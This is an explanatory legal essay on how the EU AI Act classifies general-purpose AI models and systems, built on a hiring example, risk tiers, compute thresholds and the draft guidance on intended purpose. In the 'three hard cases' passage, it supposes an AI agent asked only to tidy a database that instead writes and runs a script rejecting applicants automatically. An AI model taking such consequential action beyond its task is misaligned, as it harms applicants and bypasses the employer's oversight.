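# How the law classifies general-purpose AI when the same output can serve as content, prediction, recommendation or decision

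## Models, systems, roles and risk tiers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The best-known examples are the large language models inside chat assistants. The same model can draft a letter, estimate a probability, advise a user or trigger an action in another program, so lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate the model, each use of it, or both. The European Union chose both in its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Data protection law, medical and financial regulation, liability law and some US state statutes also apply to these uses but classify them differently.

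### One sentence in four products

An employer advertises a job that requires five skills. A general-purpose model compares an application with the advertisement and writes that the applicant "lacks two of the five required skills". Four recruitment products make use of this sentence:

- Product A puts it into a draft note for a recruiter, who can edit, keep or delete it.
- Product B feeds it into a score of the applicant's likely success in the job.
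- Product C combines it with the model's sentences about the other applicants and produces a suggested shortlist.
- Product D uses it as the trigger for a rejection, which goes out automatically.

The model and its output are identical in all four cases. The cases differ in the software around the model, what the seller built the product to do, and how much a person does between the output and the outcome for the applicant.

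### Models and systems

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Those outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

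A model is one component of such a system. It turns input data into output data, but a recruiter can do little with it until somebody adds at least an interface. The European Commission relies on this point in its guidance on AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps with outside tools. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it is a system because it usually has some form of interface. Products A to D are systems for the same reason.

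Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act's rules for models cover only general-purpose models. If a company trained a small model only to match CVs with job advertisements, it would have no duties under the Act for the model itself. A recruitment product built on that model would still be an AI system, subject to the rules for AI systems.

A general-purpose AI system falls between the two. It is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly, as with a chat assistant, or build it into something else. Under *Recital 100*, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, a system is general-purpose when integrating the model gives it the capability to serve a variety of purposes. A tool that accepts only CVs and returns only skill comparisons would probably not meet that test, even if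 it ran on the same model as the assistant.

### Providers and deployers

A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its authority, other than for private purposes. An employer that screens applicants with product C is therefore a deployer, but an applicant who polishes a cover letter at home with a chat assistant is not, because that use is private.

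The simplest version of the hiring example involves three companies. A developer supplies the model and is its provider. A software vendor builds the model into product C, sells the product under its own brand, and is the provider of the system (in the Act's terms, a "downstream provider", because it integrates a model). An employer uses the product and is the deployer. Nannini and colleagues describe the model and the system as distinct regulatory objects, each with its own provider and obligations.

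Companies often hold more than one of these roles. A model developer that sells its own recruitment product is the provider of both the model and the product. An employer that commissions product D under its own name for internal use is both provider and deployer, because the legal term "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. Roles can also change after the sale, for instance when a customer uses a system for a new purpose. The scope provisions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, also cover providers and deployers in other countries if people use the system's output in the Union.

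### Tiers for systems

The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public overview of the law, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

The top tier consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The ninth, which the EU added in 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

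Next come high-risk systems, which carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and secure the system against attack, and they must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements before they supply it. A system can enter this tier by either of two routes:

- The product route, through Annex I, covers AI in goods that EU product legislation already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. The AI must be a safety component of the product, or be the product itself, and the product must be one that requires a third-party conformity assessment.
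- The use route, through Annex III, is a list of sensitive fields that includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration. The Commission's example from employment is software that sorts CVs.

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if its task is narrow, preparatory or otherwise minor. The tier of each of the four hiring products depends on that exemption and on the product's intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and planned a final version for the end of the year, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

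The third tier consists of transparency duties under Article 50. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, deployers must disclose deepfakes, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones. Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents and the rules they trigger lists Article 50 as the only AI Act entry for an ordinary customer service agent. It also lists the EU's data protection law and, if the agent runs on an online platform, the Digital Services Act. They add that the agent becomes high-risk if a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions.

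Everything else falls into the lowest tier, where the Act imposes almost no obligations. In every tier, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

Placement in these tiers follows use. The customer service agent shows this, and so does the amended definition of a safety component. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators explain that a component fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. AI that merely adds convenience or better performance does not, and its presence inside a regulated product changes nothing by itself. (A component whose failure would endanger people or property is a safety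 component regardless.)

The rule has exceptions. The Article 50 marking duty applies because a system generates synthetic content, however that content is used. A provider breaches the ninth prohibition by supplying a system intended to produce the banned material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and for which such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. A deployer breaches it only by using a system to produce such material.

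### Tiers for models

The second set of tiers has two levels, general-purpose models and general-purpose models with systemic risk. The legal definition of the first level requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but gives no test for either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rough measure, which is not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication) to train it, and if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

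The Commission chose 10²³ operations because that figure is typical for a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and a large amount of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after roughly 17 trillion tokens. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that scale and another 126 possible cases, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

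The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, and in its examples a model's capabilities can outweigh the compute threshold. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech produces text and exceeds the threshold tenfold, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. The same applies to models that only upscale images or compose songs. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if, in an exceptional case, it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

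Providers of general-purpose models must document them for the companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Models released under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions. The documentation is meant to tell the vendor of product B what the model can and cannot do, which the vendor needs to know to meet its own obligations for the system.

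The higher tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. Since companies allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The additional duties include evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting incidents and maintaining cybersecurity.

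A provider can contest the presumption with evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission treats mitigations as part of the duties that come with the tier. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so a model's reach counts to some extent alongside its capabilities.

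The weakness of this scheme is that the most advanced models keep changing, while the threshold stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission uses its power to change it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold still covers the leading models, but it also covers a growing number that are no longer among the most advanced, and it is up to each provider to prove that its model is one of these.

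According to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The model in the hiring example is therefore in the same tier in all four products. If its developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, the developer has the systemic-risk duties even if every customer only drafts notes with it. The developer's duties would be the same if product D rejected applicants automatically.

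Supervision is also split between models and systems. The Commission alone enforces the duties on models, through its AI Office, and national authorities supervise most systems. But where one company or corporate group provides both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises the system too, except in certain sectors such as law enforcement and finance. A national authority would therefore supervise an independent vendor of product C, while the AI Office would normally supervise a model developer selling the same product. An employer outside the developer's group stays under national supervision in both cases.

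### The timetable

The Act applies in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses, the part of the Act that matters most for the hiring example. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions and the AI literacy duty |
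| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I |

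Model providers thus had a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not fine them for breaches. Since August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The duties for high-risk systems were delayed because the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025 for the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow to demonstrate compliance. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available. Parliament and Council rejected that mechanism and insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI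 has been published* (2026) recounts. The duties will therefore start on those dates even if the remaining standards are not ready.

Products already on sale get further relief. If a vendor lawfully places a recruitment system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties do not apply to it until the vendor significantly changes its design. Until then, the vendor may keep selling the same type and model. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the relief ends on 2 August 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and describe later updates as minor. The postponement does not affect data protection law, which already applies to all four hiring products.

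## What the law means by content, prediction, recommendation and decision

The four hiring products seem to match, one for one, the four outputs in the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Product A produces content (a draft note), product B a prediction (a score), product C a recommendation (a shortlist) and product D a decision (a rejection). These four words help to settle whether a product is an AI system. The duties come from other provisions that classify products differently, so they are not lightest for content and heaviest for decisions.

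### The four words

The list comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, whose 2019 definition of an AI system listed predictions, recommendations and decisions. Member countries added "content" in a revised definition they approved in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The EU had used the word earlier, in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but the final Act follows the OECD's revised wording almost exactly.

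The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the official explanation of the four words in about a page. This explanation is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

- A prediction is an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. The Commission's examples are the real-time predictions of a self-driving car and forecasts of energy use from smart meters, weather data and consumer behaviour.
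- Content is new material, such as text, images, video or music.
- A recommendation is a suggestion of a specific action, product or service. It can also be a potential decision that people will evaluate, such as a candidate to hire.
- A decision is a conclusion or choice that the system makes itself, in a fully automated process that produces an outcome without human intervention.

These categories overlap. The Commission acknowledges that content is technically a sequence of predictions or decisions, and says it is listed separately because generative systems so commonly produce it. A language model predicts one token after another, so the sentence "lacks two of the five required skills" is a chain of predictions that the recruiter receives as content. It is arguably also a prediction about the applicant, because the model estimates an unknown value, the applicant's actual skills, from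 the application alone.

The Commission says that recommendations "become decisions" if software applies them automatically. If the vendor of product C removed the step in which a recruiter confirms the shortlist, the product would then make decisions, even though its output would stay the same.

The European Commission adds that the categories differ in their level of human involvement, but its account is hard to follow. It describes predictions as requiring the least human involvement, then later defines decisions as involving none. A recruiter who reads a prediction and then chooses whether to reject a candidate is more involved than one whose software sends the rejection. The Commission may have meant the human effort needed to produce an output, but a decision needs no more of that than a prediction does. It also doesn't place content on the scale. The four categories therefore cannot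 be used to rank how much control people keep.

### A test for being an AI system

Under the general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system must meet the definition of an AI system before it can be high-risk, and its intended purpose then plays the main part in classifying it. The definition doesn't link any kind of output to a particular tier. The words "such as" also leave its list of outputs open, so it could hardly serve as a complete scheme of classification. In its definition guidelines, the Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will be subject to no duties under the Act, even though all of them produce at least one of the listed outputs or something similar.

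Even at this first step, the four words exclude little. The Commission notes that conventional software has made predictions for decades, and such software can also make recommendations. A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average produces a prediction, yet the Commission places it outside the definition. The main test is whether the system infers how to produce its outputs, using techniques such as machine learning or reasoning over encoded knowledge. The kind of output is secondary. In explaining why a sales dashboard is not an AI system, the Commission points out, among other things, that it shows totals and trends without recommending which products to promote.

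A product that runs on a large language model easily passes this test. It is less clear whether simpler software does, and *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the campaign group the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), criticises the guidelines on this point. Under the Act's preamble, a capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing because it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. The Commission nevertheless excludes some optimisation methods that, by its own account, can infer. Its indications for exclusion include that a method has been used for many years and that a basic statistical rule could match the system's performance. ICCL calls the reasoning "bizarre" and considers a method's age irrelevant.

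The dispute matters for hiring because of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weighs several factors to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The Commission names it in the passage on excluded optimisation methods. A vendor could use it to score applicants and get the same number as product B. That score is probably a high-risk use if the method falls within the definition, but the AI Act does not apply to it otherwise. ICCL argues that the exclusion covers regression only where it makes an optimisation run better, and that a regression that evaluates people remains an AI system. This seems the better reading, because the Commission's examples there are weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, and it contrasts better computational performance with changes to a decision-making model. But a vendor could quote the sentence on logistic regression to argue the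 opposite. The Commission promised updates when it first released the text, in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), yet the version it adopted that July still contains the disputed passages.

### Duties that attach to generated content

Under Article 50, duties depend on the kind of output. Providers must mark synthetic content in a way that is machine-readable and detectable, and deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain published texts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain both duties but are not binding. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 and put off formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations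 for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, provides the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

For the marking duty, text means characters or numbers in a sequence that people can read for meaning. A system generates content when it produces new material, for instance from a prompt, and manipulates content when it alters existing material. A mixture of human and machine writing counts as synthetic. The European Commission leaves out several kinds of output:

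- a selection or ranking of existing material, as in a music playlist, and the results of internal tools that extract and structure data but do not summarise it
- short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, including single words and data labels
- source code, with the comments that programmers write in it
- messages between machines that no person sees
- the intermediate reasoning of an AI agent, and actions such as a web request that people are not meant to perceive directly

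A narrow exemption also covers internal business use. It applies only if the output is strictly technical, it is intended only for a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, and safeguards keep it from leaving those organisations. The Commission's examples include engineering designs and technical instructions. A note about a job applicant hardly resembles these, so the vendor of product A probably has to mark it.

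The Act exempts systems from marking to the extent that they only assist with standard editing, or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Standard editing prepares existing material for publication. The European Commission's list of exempt changes includes spelling, grammar, formatting, minor stylistic polishing, translation and transcription. Summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning. If a recruiter writes a note and product A corrects the grammar, the vendor need not mark the result, but if product A condenses a CV into a note, the vendor must. If a product does both, the vendor has to mark only the condensed notes. Exempting translation is generous, since a mistranslated job title can mislead a recruiter as badly as a poor summary.

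The disclosure duty for text depends much more on what happens to the output. It applies only when a deployer publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. It does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people who know the subject, so a spell-check is not enough. A labour ministry that publishes a model's report on hiring trends without reading it must label it. If an expert reviews the same report and the ministry takes editorial responsibility, the ministry does not have to label it, but the provider must still mark the text.

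The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine also depends on how an output reaches them. If a chatbot tells an applicant that she lacks two of the five required skills, its provider must have designed it to identify itself as AI, unless it is obvious that she is dealing with one. If a recruiter properly reviews the same sentence and sends it, the European Commission does not consider this a direct interaction with an AI system. Merely being able to step in does not count as review.

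### The verbs in Annex III

The list of high-risk uses describes those uses largely through verbs. A system is on the list if its provider intends it to "determine" access to education, "evaluate" exam results or creditworthiness, "allocate" tasks on the basis of personal traits, or "monitor" students for prohibited behaviour. Most of these verbs fit more than one of the four kinds of output; for example, a system can evaluate somebody with a number, a ranked list or a paragraph.

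The European Commission takes this view in the Annex III part of its draft classification guidelines. Evaluating a candidate means assessing suitability, merit or potential in any way, whether through scores, rankings, predictive models or "qualitative judgements derived from data inputs". The assessment does not have to determine who gets the job, but it must appreciably influence the decision. The phrase next to it, "analyse and filter job applications", covers systems that compare a candidate's experience with the job description where this may restrict the candidate's access to the job. The sentence in the hiring example makes that comparison. Product A is therefore probably a listed use, even though its output is only a draft, unless the Article 6(3) exemption applies.

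The word "decisions" appears both in the definition and in one Annex III entry, which covers systems intended "to make decisions affecting terms of work-related relationships", along with promotion and dismissal. Under the definition guidelines, a decision involves no human at all. For the Annex III entry, the European Commission includes cases in which a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. A system that suggests whom to promote therefore produces a recommendation under the definition, but may count as making decisions under Annex III. The two readings are compatible because the word serves a different purpose in each provision, but a vendor cannot assume that the label under one also applies under the other.

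For the four hiring products, the results are as follows. The last column leaves the Article 6(3) exemption aside.

| Product | Closest word in the definition | Must the provider mark the output? | Listed use in Annex III? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: draft note | Content | Probably | Probably |
| B: score | Prediction | No, if people see only a short score | Yes |
| C: shortlist | Recommendation | No, if it only ranks existing applications | Yes |
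| D: automatic rejection | Decision | Only if the model writes the rejection letter | Yes |

The duty to mark is most likely to apply to product A, which leaves the most to the recruiter. Products B, C and D can fall outside this duty, even though they are more clearly covered by the high-risk list.

### Whether the category belongs to the output or to the use

If lawyers read the four words as properties of the output itself, they cannot explain how a recommendation becomes a decision when software applies it automatically. They would also have to classify the hiring sentence as content in all four products, and could not distinguish the draft note from the trigger for a rejection. The marking duty comes closest to fitting this reading, because a provider can often tell whether to mark an output by looking at it.

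The alternative is to base the category on how the output is used. The European Commission's draft provides good evidence for this approach. It describes a tool that compares a candidate's CV with a job description and suggests improvements to the candidate alone. The draft places this tool outside the high-risk list because the employer has no control over it. The tool could return the same sentence as in the hiring example, which the candidate can use to add a missing skill to her CV, while in a recruiter's product that sentence can keep her from getting an interview.

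Intended use alone does not determine how a system is classified either. The draft suggests that software showing recruiters an unaltered employment history may fall outside the hiring entry in Annex III, whereas software that turns the same history into an assessment of suitability is covered, even for the same vacancy. The entry therefore requires both an output that assesses somebody and an intended use in recruitment. The marking duty starts from the output, but it also has exclusions that depend on who will see the text and whether it will leave the company.

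Outputs are hard to classify because the four terms describe different things. "Content" refers to an output's form, and "prediction" to its relation to facts that the system does not have. A recommendation is addressed to somebody who can decline it, while a decision takes effect. One sentence can fit several of these categories at once, but only the product around it can make it a recommendation or a decision. The category is best assigned to the whole system, as its provider has configured it and intends it to be used.

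In its draft guidelines, the European Commission likewise treats several AI systems that jointly influence a decision about an individual as a single system, to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk tier by splitting a product into parts. The vendor of product B therefore could not rely on the argument that one module only writes text and another only adds up numbers.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a product summarises CVs for recruiters, and one summary leaves out a welding certificate that the job requires. The output is content, and the provider must mark it because it is a summary. It contains no score or verdict, yet the applicant may lose the interview. Whether the product is on the high-risk list depends on what its provider built it to do. If it is meant to keep only what matters for the vacancy, it selects information by relevance, and the European Commission regards analysis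 that affects access to later stages as filtering in practice. A neutral summariser that drops a line by mistake is harder to classify. Its provider did not intend it to filter anybody, and a single omission does not change its purpose. But it does not show an unaltered employment history either, because every summary leaves something out by choice. No example in the draft settles the point. The closest is a tool that organises CV information in a searchable database, which the Commission exempts.

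Product B could return "70%", or a paragraph explaining that the applicant has roughly a 70% chance of staying in the job for a year. Both are predictions under the definition, and both evaluate the candidate under Annex III. Only the paragraph needs a mark, because the bare figure is a short sequence of numbers. A one-word label such as "unsuitable" would also need no mark. A vendor can therefore avoid the marking duty by making its output shorter and less informative, but this doesn't change whether the system is high-risk.

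The form of an output and its effect differ most when the output is code. For example, an employer asks an AI agent to tidy up its applicant database, and the agent writes and runs a script that sets every applicant without two of the required skills to "rejected". The provider does not have to mark the script, because it is source code, and changing a database entry does not count as generating synthetic content. But the applicants are rejected without human intervention, so the agent has made a decision as the definition guidelines use the term, with the same effect as product D. If the agent had to wait for a recruiter's approval, its script would be closer to a recommendation, though the recruiter may be unable to read the code. An agent sold for screening applicants would be on the high-risk list whether or not it needed that approval. For a general coding agent, being on the list depends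 on whether its provider's intended purpose includes recruitment.

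## Intended purpose and the general-purpose assistant

A recruiter can get the sentence "lacks two of the five required skills" without any of the four hiring products, by pasting a CV and a job advertisement into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot and asking it to compare them. The assistant is a general-purpose AI system, and its provider may never have mentioned recruitment. Its tier under the AI Act depends on its intended purpose, but the Commission and the software industry disagree about how to establish that purpose for a tool that can do almost anything with text.

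### The legal definitions

Article 6(2) makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk, and nearly every entry in that list covers systems "intended to be used" for a particular purpose. The European Commission names two exceptions, the entries on remote biometric identification and on emergency calls.

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, in a particular context and under particular conditions, "as specified in the information supplied by the provider". That information consists of the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The intended purpose therefore depends on the provider's intention, as shown by what the provider has written and said about the product.

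Lawyers do not always read the definition this way. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) states that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which mentions only the provider. A customer who puts an assistant to a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties, but under a separate rule about what happens after the sale.

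Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The concept matters mainly for systems that are already high-risk, because Article 9 requires their providers to assess the risks of both intended use and such misuse. The vendor of product C, for example, might have to consider that managers will use its shortlisting tool to choose whom to dismiss.

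### Why product safety law asks what a thing is for

The Act's conformity assessments follow the model of existing EU product safety legislation, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Under that legislation, a manufacturer must show that a product is safe before selling it, which it can only do for particular uses. A ladder manufacturer, for example, tests whether a ladder holds a person climbing it, but does not test it as a bridge between two roofs. The intended purpose determines which tests to run, which limits to print on the label and which accidents to expect.

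According to the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, the AI Act requires providers to assess a system's intended use before they put it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anybody has used it. Customers' behaviour could hardly be the main test, since a new product has no customers yet.

This approach suits a CV filter better than an assistant. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that providers can set clear boundaries for a system when they release it, and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Their example is Article 15, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare how accurate the system is. Measuring accuracy requires a standard for telling right outputs from wrong ones. The provider of a CV filter can count how often it misreads a qualification. If an assistant is also meant to mark essays and assess loan applications,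 its provider needs a separate measure for each task, and some tasks have no agreed standard.

### The 2021 proposal and the Council's text

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems by intended purpose, on the assumption that a provider knows what its system is for. It contained no rules for general-purpose AI, as the employers' federation BusinessEurope pointed out when the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, was preparing its own version.

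The Council adopted that version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. At the time, "general-purpose" suggested recognition software more than chatbots. *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, gives the examples of speech recognition and an image recognition program that somebody could build into a live facial recognition system.

Articles 4a to 4c of the Council's text extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use as high-risk systems or as components of them. The requirements would have applied only after the Commission specified how to adapt them, in an implementing act based on an impact assessment. A provider could avoid them by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information, but the exclusion had to be in good faith and did not count if the provider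 had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to act against it.

Under this text, the duties applied whenever a high-risk use was possible. BusinessEurope objected that this "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and predicted that Europe would lose access to some systems. The final Act omits Articles 4a to 4c. According to the European Parliament's research service, the legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Systems remained subject to the test of intended purpose.

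### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

In paragraphs 10 and 11 of its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission repeats the definition of intended purpose and asks providers to describe a system's functions and envisaged uses unambiguously. Under paragraph 13, providers assess for themselves whether a use is high-risk, and national authorities supervise them. Paragraph 77 equates "intended to be used" with the purpose "as defined by the provider". If that purpose does not include a use listed in Annex III, the system cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2).

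Paragraph 12 deals with systems that have several purposes, including general-purpose ones. Together with the paragraphs around it, it contains an argument in five steps:

1. A system is on the high-risk list if its intended purpose includes a listed use, even if it has many other purposes.
2. All of the provider's materials count as evidence of the intended purpose.
3. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission deems its purpose to include high-risk uses.
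4. This applies "in particular" where the system is capable of such uses and they are reasonably foreseeable.
5. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning effectively provide for or promote the excluded uses.

An assistant can therefore be high-risk because its provider sells it for every purpose, even if no document mentions recruitment, credit or any other listed use.

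### Testing the argument

**One listed purpose is enough to bring a system under Annex III.** The annex's wording doesn't require a listed use to be the system's main purpose. The European Commission applies the same rule to entries about evaluating people, whether evaluation is the system's only purpose or one of several. A main-purpose test would be easy to evade, because a vendor could add a calendar and a translation tool to a CV filter and call the product an office suite.

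All of the provider's materials count towards the intended purpose. The definition itself lists sales materials alongside instructions for use, and paragraph 12 adds contractual arrangements, terms of service and usage policies. Providers have little reason to object to the addition, since they tend to put their exclusions in these documents.

The boldest step is to treat breadth as a purpose. The definition refers to a specific context of use, as specified by the provider, and a slogan such as "one assistant for every team" specifies none. A provider could argue that it cannot have intended a use it never specified. The Commission would presumably answer that a company offering a tool to every team also offers it to the recruitment team. This is convincing in ordinary commerce, where a knife sold for all kitchen tasks is meant for filleting fish even if the label doesn't mention fish. It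 is less convincing for a consumer slogan such as "ask me anything", which describes how to operate the product and names no task. The word "deemed" also suggests that the Commission is attributing a purpose to the provider without having found one. Breadth is good evidence of intention if the provider's materials are aimed at employers, banks or public authorities, but weak evidence if they are aimed at people at home, and paragraph 12 does not distinguish between these cases.

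The draft comes close to contradicting the Act on foreseeable uses. A foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, as the Commission confirms in paragraph 10, but two paragraphs later the Commission uses foreseeability to decide what is inside it. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) objected in its July 2026 statement on the draft that this makes the two concepts hard to tell apart. If every foreseeable use were an intended one, Article 3(13), which defines foreseeable misuse, would have nothing left to cover. The legislators can make foreseeable outcomes count when they want to, since they wrote that test into the ninth prohibition, on sexual images and child abuse material, but they put nothing similar in Annex III.

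One reading avoids the contradiction and keeps both definitions intact. The sentence about foreseeable uses begins with "This will be the case", so it presupposes the situation described in the previous sentence, where the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Foreseeability then only helps to determine which of the many listed uses the broad presentation covers. A text assistant with no access to cameras would not acquire the purpose of identifying people in a crowd, because it cannot do that. If its provider has consistently excluded recruitment, a recruiter who screens CVs with it is misusing it, even if her behaviour is predictable. The weakness of this reading is that the phrase "in particular" makes foreseeability an example, when it ought to be a condition. The Commission could fix this by replacing the phrase with "only".

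Commentators interpret the draft differently. DLA Piper finds a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, which the provider can rebut by clearly excluding high-risk uses. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) says more cautiously that the purpose of such systems "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues omit the condition that the system be broadly marketed, so in their summary every general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials.

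The step with the firmest basis is that a bare disclaimer does not exclude a use from the intended purpose. Since the definition of intended purpose includes promotional materials, a provider cannot advertise a use on its website and exclude it in the small print. The draft is less clear about a provider that excludes recruitment in its terms of service and mentions it nowhere else. The Commission rejects such a disclaimer only where the rest of the presentation promotes the use, but it also wants providers to describe limits coherently "across all materials".

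Paragraph 77 makes the provider's own definition of the purpose decisive. Because it refers back to the general part of the draft, which includes paragraph 12, "as defined by the provider" has to mean as shown by everything the provider has published. Paragraph 77 leaves out how customers actually use the system. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's stated intention to actual use. The draft gives authorities little scope to do so. Evidence that thousands of recruiters screen CVs with an assistant would show that this use is foreseeable, but under the reading above that matters only if the provider has failed to exclude it. Under the Council's 2022 text, the same evidence could have invalidated the exclusion.

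### The objection that most assistants would become high-risk

BSA, a trade association of business software companies, criticizes paragraphs 11 and 12 of the draft guidelines for turning the test of intended purpose into a "capability test" (*Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). It argues that a general-purpose system can serve many purposes and that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use, so the distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems would disappear. BSA's earlier reply to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), said that the paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems.

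Part of this rests on a misreading. BSA says the draft treats a system as high-risk unless the provider "consistently prevents" every high-risk use, but paragraph 12 requires the provider to limit or exclude such uses in how it describes the system, which is much easier than making them technically impossible. The Act also presupposes that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk, since Article 25 has a rule for customers who turn such a system into a high-risk one. Paragraph 12 fits with this as long as the provider of a general-purpose system can realistically write an exclusion that works.

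BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. This could backfire if the sentence narrows the rule, because deleting it would leave a broader one. Any system presented broadly and without consistent exclusions would then be deemed to serve high-risk purposes, regardless of how well it could serve them.

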